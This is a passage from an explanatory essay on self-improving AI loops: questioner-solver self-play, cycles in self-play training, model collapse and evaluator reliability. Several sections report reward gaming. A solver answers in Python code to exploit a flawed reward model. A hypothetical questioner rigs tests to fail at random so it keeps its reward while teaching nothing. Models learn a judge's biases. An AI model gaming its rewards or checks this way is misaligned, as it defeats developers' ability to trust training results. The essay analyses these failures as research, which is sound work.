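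Suppose the questions have difficulty 0.3 and the solver has ability 0. The solver answers about 43% correctly, below the 50% target, so the questioner lowers the difficulty to, say, 0.2. The solver then trains, and its ability rises to 0.5. It now answers 57.4% correctly, 7.4 points above the target. If the difficulty had stayed at 0.3, it would have answered 55.0% correctly, only 5.0 points above the target. After the solver's training, the questions needed to be harder, but the questioner had made them easier.

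For the general case, let δ be the questioner's lead, τ − φ, and let η be the amount by which the solver improves.

1. If δ is positive, success is below 50% and the questioner's score rises as difficulty falls. The slope of the score is −s(δ), where s(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) is always positive.
2. The solver's improvement changes the lead to δ − η. If δ lies between 0 and η, the new lead is negative, success is above 50%, and the slope is now +s(η − δ).
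3. A small step of size α along the old slope changes the difficulty by −α·s(δ). The new score therefore changes by about −α·s(δ)·s(η − δ), which is always a loss.

In the example, s(0.3) is 0.244 and s(0.2) is 0.248, so the loss is about 0.06α. The cosine between the old and new directions is −1, which is the most extreme form of gradient conflict. A smaller step reduces the loss but never turns it into a gain. The same thing happens with the directions reversed if the solver gets worse and the questioner is slightly behind.

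The condition on δ is quite demanding because the solver has to go from below 50% to above 50% on the same questions within a single round. If the questions are far too hard for the solver, the questioner should still make them easier after the solver has improved, and if they are too easy, it should still make them harder. The proof also assumes that all the questions have nearly the same difficulty. If difficulties were spread evenly from −2 to 2, raising the solver's ability from 0 to 0.5 would reverse the desired change in difficulty for only one question in eight.

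Another assumption is that the solver improves by η whatever questions it gets. In a real loop, its progress depends on the questions. It presumably learns less from badly aimed ones, which would make η smaller and a reversal less likely.

Running the simplified model for more rounds weakens the conclusion further. Suppose the solver gains 0.5 per round and the questioner catches up fully each time. The difficulty goes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, and never falls, because the questioner starts every round behind the solver. A questioner that begins slightly ahead may make one update in the wrong direction, but then the solver overtakes it, and the questioner's updates point towards harder questions as long as the solver keeps improving. So the theorem shows that an update can be out of date by the time it matters. For the difficulty to swing back and forth, the questioner would have to keep overshooting,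 or the solver would sometimes have to get worse.

### What happened in real runs

Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero and tested solvers from different rounds on questions from different rounds, using another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to supply the correct answers. If the loop were working smoothly, each new set of questions would be harder for any given solver, and each new solver would do better on any given set, but neither pattern held consistently. The third questioner's questions were harder than before, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. When the questioner and solver came from the same round, accuracy averaged about 0.443 and showed no trend towards 0.5.

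The fourth questioner is the best evidence that difficulty reversed, because all the solvers answered its questions more accurately. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation. If the third questioner had made its questions too hard, making them easier in round four was the right thing to do, and the accuracies would look much the same.

The average accuracy of 0.443 is weaker evidence than it seems that R-Zero's questioner misses its target of 50% agreement with the majority answer. When the majority is right, 50% agreement means 50% accuracy, but the majority is sometimes wrong, and then accuracy is at most 50% and usually lower. Even a questioner that always hit the target would therefore average below 0.5.

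Huang and colleagues had made a similar test over the first three rounds, with 200 questions from each. The solver from the end of round one scored 59% on the first set, 53% on the second and 47% on the third, so the questions were getting harder. Their results also give a rough check on when the theorem's condition holds:

| Round | Accuracy on that round's questions before the solver trained | After |
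|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 50.5% |

The solver clearly crossed 50% in the first round, but the next questions were harder for it, as would happen if the questioner had caught up. The crossing in round three is too small to rely on, since each percentage has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. This is only a rough check because the questioner's reward depends on agreement, while these percentages measure accuracy.

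Questions also got harder in another coupled system, described in *π-Play* (2026). A fixed solver scored 57.1 on questions written after 50 training steps and 45.1 on those written after 150. So reversals can happen, but the questions got harder overall in two of these three experiments.

### Fixing the difficulty scale

Fan and colleagues address this problem with DARC, a system that measures each question's difficulty by the success rate of a fixed copy of the starting model, rather than that of a solver that is still learning. The questioner receives a document and a target success rate: 80% for an easy question, 50% for a medium one or 20% for a hard one. Its reward is 1 minus the gap between the target and the measured rate, or −1 if the question has no basis in the document. Because the measuring model never changes, a question that gets a good score early in training will also get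 one later.

The solver trains only after the questioner has finished. The questioner writes up to 60,000 questions, and the solver works through them from easy to hard. To label each question, the solver reads the source document, answers several times and takes a majority vote. Access to the document should make these labels more reliable than R-Zero's. The solver then learns to reach the same answers without the document.

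Fan and colleagues report an average gain of 10.9 points across three starting models and nine tests. They measured this gain against models with no further training, so it reflects the effect of the whole system. Comparisons with other self-play systems are more informative about the value of fixing the scale. One of these systems, SPICE, also draws its questions from documents but keeps the questioner and solver coupled. Fan and colleagues ran it on the same documents as DARC.

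| System | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Qwen, 8 billion | OctoThinker, 8 billion | Average gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.9 | 49.9 | 24.6 | |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 6.9 |
| SPICE | 50.2 | 53.9 | 38.4 | 8.7 |
| DARC | 52.2 | 56.3 | 40.6 | 10.9 |

DARC scores 4.0 points higher than R-Zero and 2.2 higher than SPICE, but even the 2.2 points include the effect of the new way of producing answers. When Fan and colleagues replaced their trained questioner with an ordinary model, the four-billion-parameter solver scored 1.2 points lower in mathematics and 1.4 lower in general reasoning. They did not try restoring the coupling while leaving everything else the same, which would have been the most direct test of their theory.

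The fixed scale does seem to measure real difficulty, since every solver tested did worse on the medium questions than on the easy ones, and worse still on the hard ones. Questions written by the four-billion-parameter questioner also raised the eight-billion-parameter model's average in mathematics from 63.3 to 70.9, almost the same as the 71.1 it reached with a questioner of its own size.

But a fixed difficulty scale becomes less useful as the AI improves, because the hard questions become easy. On the simplified model's ability scale, an AI that starts out answering a question correctly 20% of the time will do so 50% of the time once its ability has risen by 1.4, and 80% of the time once it has risen by 2.8. To keep making progress, the developer then has to train a new questioner against the stronger AI, so the target still moves, but in occasional jumps. DARC's training curve rose steadily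 without a collapse, but it covers only one pass through one set of questions, so it can't show whether training would stay stable over repeated passes.

### When moving questions help

In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only one side, the questioner or the solver, learns. Their system trains a model to answer questions using a search engine. The questioner starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads back to it. To check the question, the model then has to answer it from the documents the questioner found, mixed with four unrelated ones. If the model succeeds, the solver tries the question using only the search engine.

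| Roles trained | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|
| Neither | 41.5 |
| Questioner only | 41.7 |
| Solver only | 44.2 |
| Both | 49.5 |

Training both roles added 8.0 points, while training only one added 0.2 or 2.7, depending on the role. When the questioner was frozen, the solver soon got about 90% of the training questions right, and its scores on two outside tests rose and then fell. When both learned, the solver's accuracy on the training questions rose, then dipped slightly as the questions got harder, but its scores on the outside tests held up.

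This is good evidence that a changing supply of questions can be better than a fixed one, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because Lu and colleagues use a different reward for the questioner, the solver's failure rate. In the simplified model this is 1 − σ(φ − τ), which rises with difficulty whatever the solver's ability, so the questioner always has an incentive to make its questions harder, and that incentive never reverses. A frozen questioner is also not a fair substitute for DARC, which trains its questioner to cover a range of difficulties.

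A questioner rewarded whenever the solver fails could write impossible questions, which the document check is meant to prevent. Without the check, the average score fell from 60.0 to 49.5 on the simpler tests and from 41.6 to 36.7 on those requiring multi-step reasoning. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward without such a check, and some of their runs degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern, the solver replied to most requests in Python code because a flawed reward model gave such replies high scores. Adding a separate score for the quality of questions and answers solved the problem, and they report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

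These failures suggest that bad data may be a bigger problem than a moving target. The most careful test is in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), where a questioner writes short Python programs and a solver predicts their output. A filter admits a program to the training data only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter on, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three combinations of rewards tested, including one that rewarded the solver just for agreeing with itself. With the filter off, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations tested.

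Admitting 5% of the programs that the filter would have rejected lowered accuracy only from 67.4% to 66.8%, although the solver's reward during training had already begun to diverge from its true accuracy. Admitting 40% of them lowered accuracy to 0.4%.

Chen and colleagues cite this work as showing that collapse is the default when either the filter or the reward fails. But the filter mattered more than the reward, since runs with the filter on did not collapse even when the reward had no connection to the truth. The questioner and solver were both learning in every run, so that alone can't explain why some runs collapsed. Pu and colleagues also rewarded the questioner for the solver's failures, though, so their experiment doesn't show how much trouble R-Zero's 50% target causes.

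The theorem's reversals therefore seem more likely to slow progress than to stop it. An outdated update wastes a step, but the questioner can correct it in the next round as long as the questions are valid and the solver is still learning. The waste could still matter for takeoff speed if each round takes a lot of time or compute, because a loop that spends a third of its rounds undoing earlier ones needs three rounds to make one round's net progress.

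Developers can also reduce the waste without holding the difficulty scale fixed. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) takes 80% of each round's training problems from the latest questioner and 20% from a store of older problems. After each round, it re-estimates the difficulty of the reused problems from the solver's most recent attempts, so the labels reflect the solver's current ability.

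## When each version beats the last but the series goes in circles

An outdated update usually lowers a system's score, but a self-improvement loop can also fail to make progress when every version beats the last. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each version to beat the one before. Version 1 always plays rock, so version 2 learns to play paper, version 3 learns scissors and version 4 learns rock. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, but after three rounds of training the program plays the same way it did at the start.

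### How to recognise a cycle

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defines a cycle as a list of strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Versions in a training run can form such a "loop of wins" while still getting stronger overall. The run goes in circles in the strict sense only if it also returns to an earlier behaviour, for example if version 4 gets the same results as version 1 against every opponent.

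Versions can beat each other in a loop only when the result depends on the opponent or when each version faces different questions. On a single fixed exam, if version 2 scores higher than version 1 and version 3 scores higher than version 2, then version 3 must score higher than version 1. Researchers can therefore look for a cycle by saving every version and playing each against all the others and against outside opponents that never train.

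| Pattern | Newest version against the previous one | Newest against much earlier ones | Score against outside opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Wins | Wins by more | Rises |
| Swings around a rising trend | Sometimes loses | Usually wins | Rises unevenly |
| Plateau | About even | About even with any since the plateau began | Stays level |
| Cycle | Wins | Loses to some, draws with the one it repeats | Goes through the same values again |

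Chance can produce what looks like a cycle. If three versions are equally strong and luck decides each match, the three matches between them have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are loops. A quarter of such trios would therefore appear to form a loop, so a loop is evidence of a real cycle only if the same versions win when the matches are replayed. It is also possible to miss a real cycle. Someone who has saved rock and paper but not scissors will conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full.

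### How correct gradients lead in circles

Rock-paper-scissors jumps from one strategy to the next, but training by small steps can circle too. The simplest example has two players who control one number each. The first chooses x to make the product xy as small as possible, and the second chooses y to make it as large as possible. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so with a step size of 0.1,

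x_new = x − 0.1y and y_new = y + 0.1x.

Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). Each step turns it by about 5.7 degrees around the origin, so a full lap takes about 63 steps. Each step also multiplies its distance from the origin by √1.01, so the pair is 37% further out after one lap and 64% after 100 steps. With a step size of 0.01, a lap takes 628 steps and adds only 3% to the distance, but the pair still circles.

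Each player's step would improve its own result if the other player stood still. The first player's step would lower xy by 0.1y², and the second player's would raise it by 0.1x². But each gradient is correct only if the opponent stands still, and both players move at once. Their joint step points along (−y, x). Its inner product with the pair's position (x, y) is −xy + xy = 0, so the pair always moves at right angles to the line from the origin. The steps therefore never lead towards the origin, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, the point where neither player can gain by moving alone.

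The cosine between one joint step and the next is 0.995, so consecutive updates point in almost the same direction, but after about 32 steps the update points the opposite way. Comparing only neighbouring steps would miss this cycle.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, found a general way to separate this rotation from ordinary descent. They put all the players' gradients in one list and let a matrix H record how each entry changes when each parameter changes. Any such matrix splits into two parts:

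H = S + A, where S = (H + Hᵀ)/2 and A = (H − Hᵀ)/2.

Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged. If A is zero everywhere, the players are in effect minimizing one shared function, and training settles as it would with a single objective. If S is zero everywhere, training with very small steps leaves a certain quantity unchanged. The xy game has S = 0, and the unchanged quantity is ½(x² + y²), so the distance from the origin stays fixed. In most games, both S and A are nonzero.

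### Real progress and rotation in the same game

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues made a similar split for the results of matches. Let φ(v, w) measure how strongly agent v beats agent w. In a purely transitive game, every agent has a rating f and

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w),

so beating the last version means beating all the earlier ones too. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set of opponents. They proved that every two-player game of this kind, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

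For example, suppose version 2 beats version 1 by 20 points, version 3 beats version 2 by 20 points, and version 1 beats version 3 by 5 points. If each version's match against itself counts as a draw, the average scores against all three versions are −5 for version 1, 0 for version 2 and +5 for version 3. So each version is 5 points better than the last on average, even though the wins form a loop. The other 15 points of each 20-point win come from rotation. A developer who compared only neighbouring versions would overestimate the progress fourfold.

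The number of loops in a game seems to depend on the players' skill. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of loops as the width. Beginners who lose on purpose are at the narrow bottom. The wide middle has many styles, each good against some and bad against others, and these differences matter less and less near the top. They found this shape in samples of about 1,000 agents per game, mostly search programs of varying strength. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in games between people on Lichess, where loops were most common at middling ratings.

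Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, so the middle of the top can be extremely wide. Each player uses its opening moves to spell out an identity number with stones, and the two then deliberately win or lose according to a table agreed beforehand. The table can contain any pattern of results, including an enormous loop. The strategies in this loop are terrible at Go, so the proof shows that long loops exist but not that a sensible training method would ever enter one.

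### Averages, old opponents and populations

One remedy is to use the average of the versions instead of the latest one. In the xy game, the average position over the first lap is only 0.06 from the equilibrium, while the pair ends the lap 1.37 away. But as the spiral widens, the average eventually moves away too. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, it is 1.4 from the equilibrium, further than the starting point, so for averaging to work, the steps have to be small or shrink over time.

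Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues instead change the gradient by adding a pull that reduces the conserved quantity. With a pull of equal weight, the xy update becomes x_new = 0.9x − 0.1y and y_new = 0.1x + 0.9y. The distance shrinks by about 9% per step and is about 0.00005 after 100 steps. The cycle becomes a standstill, which is the best possible result here because the game offers no skill to gain.

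Another remedy is to train against past opponents as well as the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a version facing an even mixture of rock and paper does best with paper, which beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors becomes the better choice only when paper makes up more than two-thirds of a history of rock and paper. Training still cycles through the three choices, but each phase lasts longer, and their shares of the history approach a third each. The mixture is the useful product because any single choice can be beaten.

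Czarnecki and colleagues tested how large a population of opponents must be to avoid going in circles. They began with a population of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles in all the real games. Nearly all populations above a critical size, which varied by game, reached the strongest strategies. But no population size helped in the "disc game", where agents are points on a disc and each beats those up to half a turn ahead of it. A large enough population can get past the loops when there are stronger strategies to reach, but the disc game has none.

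Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues compared training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and try to win the most areas. The best method trained each useful agent against the opponents it already beat. Training agents against opponents that beat them makes the population less varied, because rock trained against paper becomes more like scissors. Plain self-play did worst when the researchers judged it by its final agent. When they kept every agent it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the three population methods, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping old versions.

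Training against old opponents wastes some of an agent's time on mistakes it no longer makes. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents learning a card game did better when they trained against copies of their current selves than against a sample of past versions. In the hardest comparison, their win rates were 43.5% and 40.6% respectively. *ShuttleArena* (2026) reports the opposite for simulated badminton. Agents trained on recent opponents stopped improving after about 3 million steps, while those trained on a wider range kept improving until 5 or 6 million. How much history to keep probably depends on how strongly the game tends to send strategies in circles.

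Outside opponents are also important for both training and evaluation. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several recipes for training agents at a card game. One recipe reserved a minimum share of games for fixed opponents, and its agents did best on all three measures of play against outsiders. But when the trained agents played one another, these agents ranked 17.7th out of 20 on average. A developer who chose the winner of that internal tournament would have rejected the agents that played best against outsiders.

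### Whether language models go in circles

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest loops of wins in work with language models. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, they searched for a program that could beat the champions of recent rounds. They then counted loops, meaning trios of programs in which a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. There were 77% fewer loops when each search tried to beat the last ten champions instead of only the last one.

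The programs nevertheless got better against 317 programs written by people, whatever the length of history, so the series as a whole did not go in circles even though it contained many loops of wins. This was true even with a history of one, although each search still had some memory of all the earlier champions because it started from them. The experiment shows that programs written by a language model can form loops. It did not test whether a language model's own training does, because it never trained the model.

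The nearest thing to a full test on models that do train is *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). It reports "cross-iteration mode cycling" in R-Zero, but it measured repetition. The share of new questions that closely matched earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, and questions can become more repetitive without returning to an earlier state. In the paper's runs, R-Zero's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 but was back down to 42.9 after five rounds. However, a model can return to an old score without returning to its old behaviour, and this pattern looks more like a decline than a cycle.

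Li and colleagues also built a version of R-Zero that remembers past questions and penalises the questioner for repeating them. They tested the starting model and the solvers from all five rounds on 200 questions from each round. Averaging their results over the five sets gives:

| Solver | Average accuracy on all five sets |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4% |
| Round 1 | 47.5% |
| Round 2 | 48.9% |
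| Round 3 | 50.7% |
| Round 4 | 53.2% |
| Round 5 | 54.7% |

No solver did more than 1.5 points worse than its predecessor on any set, which is well within sampling error. This is good evidence that the solver did not go in circles in this system. It is weaker evidence about R-Zero without the memory, where Fan and colleagues saw question difficulty swing up and down but did not show that the system returned to an earlier state.

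Other results also don't show a cycle. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained a language model by self-play on a two-player game and found that its scores against fixed opponents went up and down between checkpoints. Such scores can't show whether a late version loses to an early one. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's questioner reached a plateau, where it stopped finding new kinds of question between the first and second rounds and did not start again.

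The evidence shows swings, plateaus and declines in language-model self-play, but no closed cycle. This doesn't rule out cycles, because most of these runs lasted only three to five rounds. Even rock-paper-scissors needs four versions to complete one circle and seven to complete two. Language models may be less prone to cycles because they learn from human text first. Czarnecki and colleagues expect learning from humans first to place an agent higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer loops, but they tested games, not language tasks.

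### A questioner that the solver cannot beat

In self-play between a questioner and a solver, there is a stronger theoretical case for a stall than for a cycle. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one language model both to put bugs into real software and to repair them. The questioner earns 1 − 1.8s when the solver fixes a valid bug in a share s of its attempts, but −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts, each succeeding with probability p, its expected reward is

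1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸,

which is highest when p is about a quarter. A clever questioner can fix p at that value whatever the solver does. If it can write the tests, it can write one that passes at random a quarter of the time. If the rules forbid randomness, it can make the result depend on a scrambled code computed from the text of the solution, which is just as unpredictable. If it cannot touch the tests, it can hide a random failure in the software and make the code too tangled for the solver to find it. The questioner then has its maximum reward, and the solver has nothing to learn.

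Even a questioner with fewer options can get stuck in what Wei, Sun and colleagues call "tunnel vision". It might generate only long multiplications, adding digits whenever the solver improves. The questions stay at the target difficulty, but the solver learns little beyond multiplication and eventually stops improving even at that. This can happen because a question can be hard for reasons unrelated to useful skill, whereas a chess player has to play well to stay hard to beat.

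In practice, the bug-writing system improved steadily over 150 training steps, gaining 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks of real software problems. It did almost as well when the questioner's reward depended only on whether the bug was valid, not on the solver's success rate. This suggests that the questioner had barely begun to exploit the success-rate reward, so the experiment is a weak test of the argument, which assumes a much more capable questioner.

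This matters for takeoff because one problem eases as AI improves while the other gets worse. Loops of wins become rarer among the strongest players of a game, but a more capable questioner is better at finding tasks that keep its own reward high and teach the solver nothing. Wei, Sun and colleagues recommend basing the questions on large amounts of real code and documents, and preventing training from moving the questioner far from its original instructions. Both measures make the training process depend more on outside material and instructions.

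## What a model can gain from data it makes itself

Basing practice questions on real code and documents may be more than good engineering. Sceptics argue that a model cannot keep improving without outside material, however well its developers design the loop:

1. The data a model makes contain no information about the world that the model lacked.
2. Such data can therefore help only through selection, which requires the model to judge answers better than it generates them.
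3. Training on the selected answers closes the gap between judging and generating.
4. The gains then stop, unless something from outside the loop reopens the gap.

If this is right, a model that trains only on its own output cannot drive a fast takeoff.

### Information and computation

The claim that self-made data add nothing rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let M be some part of the world, X the data people have collected about it, and Y anything a computer works out from X alone. Then

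I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, applies this to self-training. Each new model depends on the world only through the output of the previous one, so it cannot hold more information about the world than its predecessor did.

The theorem is correct, but it uses "information" in a narrow sense. By this measure, the product of two 50-digit numbers adds nothing to the numbers, because they determine it, but a model that cannot multiply still learns something from seeing the product. The rules of chess likewise determine the best moves in every position, yet finding good ones takes a lot of computation. So the inequality limits what a closed loop can learn about facts that its data leave open, such as the melting point of a new alloy, but not the skills that the model could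 work out from what it already has. Zenil suggests that searching for simple programs that explain the data would escape the inequality, but such a search is also a computation on the same data, so the inequality still applies.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how much a model can gain from computation. A model sets its own programming tasks, without any problems from outside, and a Python interpreter provides the correct results. These follow from the rules of Python, but the model couldn't reliably work them out itself. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists the method's average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, which rose from 41.9 to 46.9 for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.9 to 52.8 for an eight-billion-parameter one.

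### The gap between judging and generating

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as in a crossword. A model can use this by writing several answers, keeping those it judges best and training on them. The gap between judging and generating is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 77% of the kept answers are correct and 54% of all answers are, the gap is 23 points, and a model that learns to imitate the kept answers perfectly improves by that much.

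The gap can also be negative. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured it on school mathematics problems, with models judging their own answers. When Qwen-1.5 models judged by multiple choice, selection improved the answers of the 7-billion-parameter model but worsened those of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. When the models reasoned step by step before giving a score, selection helped a little at every size from 1.8 billion parameters up. So whether a model judges better than it generates depends partly on how developers ask it to judge.

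R-Zero's solver judges answers by majority vote, which is easy to analyse. Suppose a model answers a question 101 times, then learns to give each answer with a probability equal to that answer's chance of winning the vote. On question A, the model is initially right 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. On question B, it is initially right 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and spreads the remaining 15% over many other wrong answers.

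| | A: right answer | A: wrong answer | B: right answer | B: most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| After one round | 98% | 2% | 29% | 71% |
| After two rounds | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

The vote makes the most common answer even more common, whether it is right or wrong. On a test with 70 questions like A and 30 like B, accuracy starts at 54%, rises to 77% after one round and falls to 70% after two. It stays at 70% because all 101 answers to each question now agree, which leaves nothing to select. The gap is 23 points in the first round, −7 in the second and zero after that.

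The model has also got worse at questions like B, which it used to get right 40% of the time and now never does. Agreement among its answers rose every round on both kinds of question, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have thought the model was steadily improving.

### Where real loops level off

In this example the gap closes because the questions never change. A questioner can reopen it by writing new questions on which the solver's answers still vary, and in R-Zero this worked for about three rounds. Li and colleagues compared R-Zero with R-Diverse, their version of it with a memory of past questions. The table gives the average change per round in both systems' mathematics scores.

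| System | Model size | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 4 billion | +2.2 | −3.1 |
| R-Diverse | 4 billion | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| R-Zero | 8 billion | +1.8 | −0.8 |
| R-Diverse | 8 billion | +2.1 | +0.5 |

R-Diverse was still improving at round five, but at less than half its earlier pace, so it may only have postponed the plateau. Part of its advantage comes from how it recognises repetition. A separate coding model turns each question into a short program, and the system compares the programs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits then counts as a repeat of one about cars and wheels if both need the same calculation. Without this step and its comparison method, the smaller model's final score fell from 52.6 to 50.5. Without the memory of earlier rounds, it fell to 49.6.

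Dineen and colleagues ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds. Between the first and second rounds, the average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 50% to 86% for the smaller model and from 71% to 92% for the larger, so most questions had already become too easy to teach much. By the end, only 6.4% of the larger questioner's output fell within the useful range of difficulty. The questioner's own answers also became less accurate. Across the experiments, between 56% and 81% were right in the first round, but only about 32% to 39% in the last. The eight-billion-parameter solver finished at 39.4 on a set of mathematics tests, barely above its starting score of 38.9.

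The system forbids the questioner from using a different random part of its vocabulary for each batch, so it cannot settle into stock phrases. Forbidding a quarter of the vocabulary raised the larger solver's final score by 4.4 points but lowered the smaller solver's by 1.8. Forbidding 15% raised the smaller solver's score by 1.0 point. The questions stayed more varied, but the answers still became less accurate.

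Random word bans contain no information about mathematics, and R-Diverse's memory contains only the system's own past questions. Since both helped, R-Zero must have plateaued before the model had learned all it could from data it made itself. The sceptical argument implies that there is a limit to such learning, but these experiments don't show where it is.

A reliable answer key doesn't prevent a plateau either. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on the models' own answers for five rounds, checking those answers against the ones supplied with each dataset. Accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge mostly rose, then levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. The weakest model gained 12.3 points on school mathematics but still finished well behind the strongest.

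Wu and colleagues then gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each test problem that it had failed and a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the training taught hardly any new abilities and mostly made the model better at picking answers it could already produce. The evidence is weak for the general-knowledge test, because each question has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. It is stronger for mathematics, although faulty reasoning can still produce the right number.

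Both the right and the wrong answers also became less varied. When Wu and colleagues trained models on school mathematics and tested them on harder algebra, two of the three training methods lowered accuracy. The third raised it, but mainly on the easier problems.

Better selection can still matter more than this suggests. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task 60% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now finish tasks it almost never completed before, and those successes can become training data for still longer tasks. How far this goes depends on whether the evaluator can recognise correct solutions to the longer tasks.

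### Model collapse

Some loops make the model worse instead of just leveling off. According to Chen and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of what they had learned and eventually degenerate. This is called model collapse, and it can happen even without a bad evaluator.

A bell curve illustrates the mechanism. If we draw 100 samples from one, fit a new curve to them, and repeat the process with each new curve, the curves tend to get narrower. One reason is that the samples lie closer, on the whole, to their own average than to the true average, so the fit underestimates the spread. Each round keeps an average of 99% of the variance (the square of the spread), which leaves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep much more raise this average, and the typical run keeps only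 about 13%. A standard correction for small samples removes the average loss, but the typical run still falls to about 36%.

Rare patterns disappear in much the same way. A pattern that appears in one in a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. If it doesn't appear, a model trained only on that sample has no examples to learn it from, and neither do its successors.

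Much less variance is lost if each round adds its samples to the old data instead of replacing it. In round t, the pool contains 100t samples and only 100 of them are new, so the new batch moves the pool's average 1/t as far. The loss of variance depends on the square of that movement, so it is 1/(100t²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, the total loss never exceeds about 1.6%.

| | Replace the old data | Add to the old data |
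|---|---|---|
| Variance lost in round t | 1/100 | 1/(100t²) |
| Average variance left after 100 rounds | 37% | 98.4% |
| Typical error in the curve's centre after 100 rounds | 0.80 of the original spread | 0.13 |
| Average variance left after endless rounds | None | 98.4% |

After 100 rounds, only 1% of the pool comes from the original curve, but the latest curve is nearly as wide as the original. The pool keeps growing, however, so each round of training takes more compute. Adding data in this way can keep a language model from collapsing, but it only preserves what was there and doesn't improve the model.

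Zenil's limit result generalises the left-hand column. Zenil argues that as the share of fresh outside data approaches zero, a model of any architecture must lose variety and its representation of the world must drift at random. A group of models that train on each other's output has the same problem, because together they still form a closed loop.

The word "must" depends on several assumptions. The self-made data in each round come only from the current model, so the result doesn't cover a growing pool that keeps data from earlier rounds. Each model also imitates all of its samples, whereas STaR and R-Zero select among them. Finally, the share of outside data has to shrink fast enough. As in Hardt's example, a round without sampling error removes a fraction of the remaining difference between model and world equal to the share of outside data. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on,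 only 1/(n+1) of the difference is left after n rounds, so it approaches zero even though the share does too. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the difference always remains. With sampling error, the difference approaches zero only if the errors shrink as well, which requires larger and larger datasets.

Zenil also exempts systems whose ground truth is built into a formal environment that a computer can run, such as a game or a compiler. This exemption is large because it covers much of mathematics and programming. Zenil's warning is still fair for loops in which a model imitates itself or is judged by another model that can also drift. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that closed loops degrade, but that nobody has to run one. For them, the open question is how little outside information is enough to prevent this degradation.

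### Which evaluators can support a long loop

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how hard it is for a wrong answer to pass.

| Evaluator | What it establishes | How a loop can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Each step follows from the axioms | Someone has stated the wrong theorem |
| Tests and program execution | The program works in the cases tried | It fails in cases that nobody tested |
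| Reward model, or a language model as judge | The answer resembles what people tend to approve | The model learns the judge's biases |
| The model's own confidence or agreement | The model is consistent | It becomes consistently wrong |

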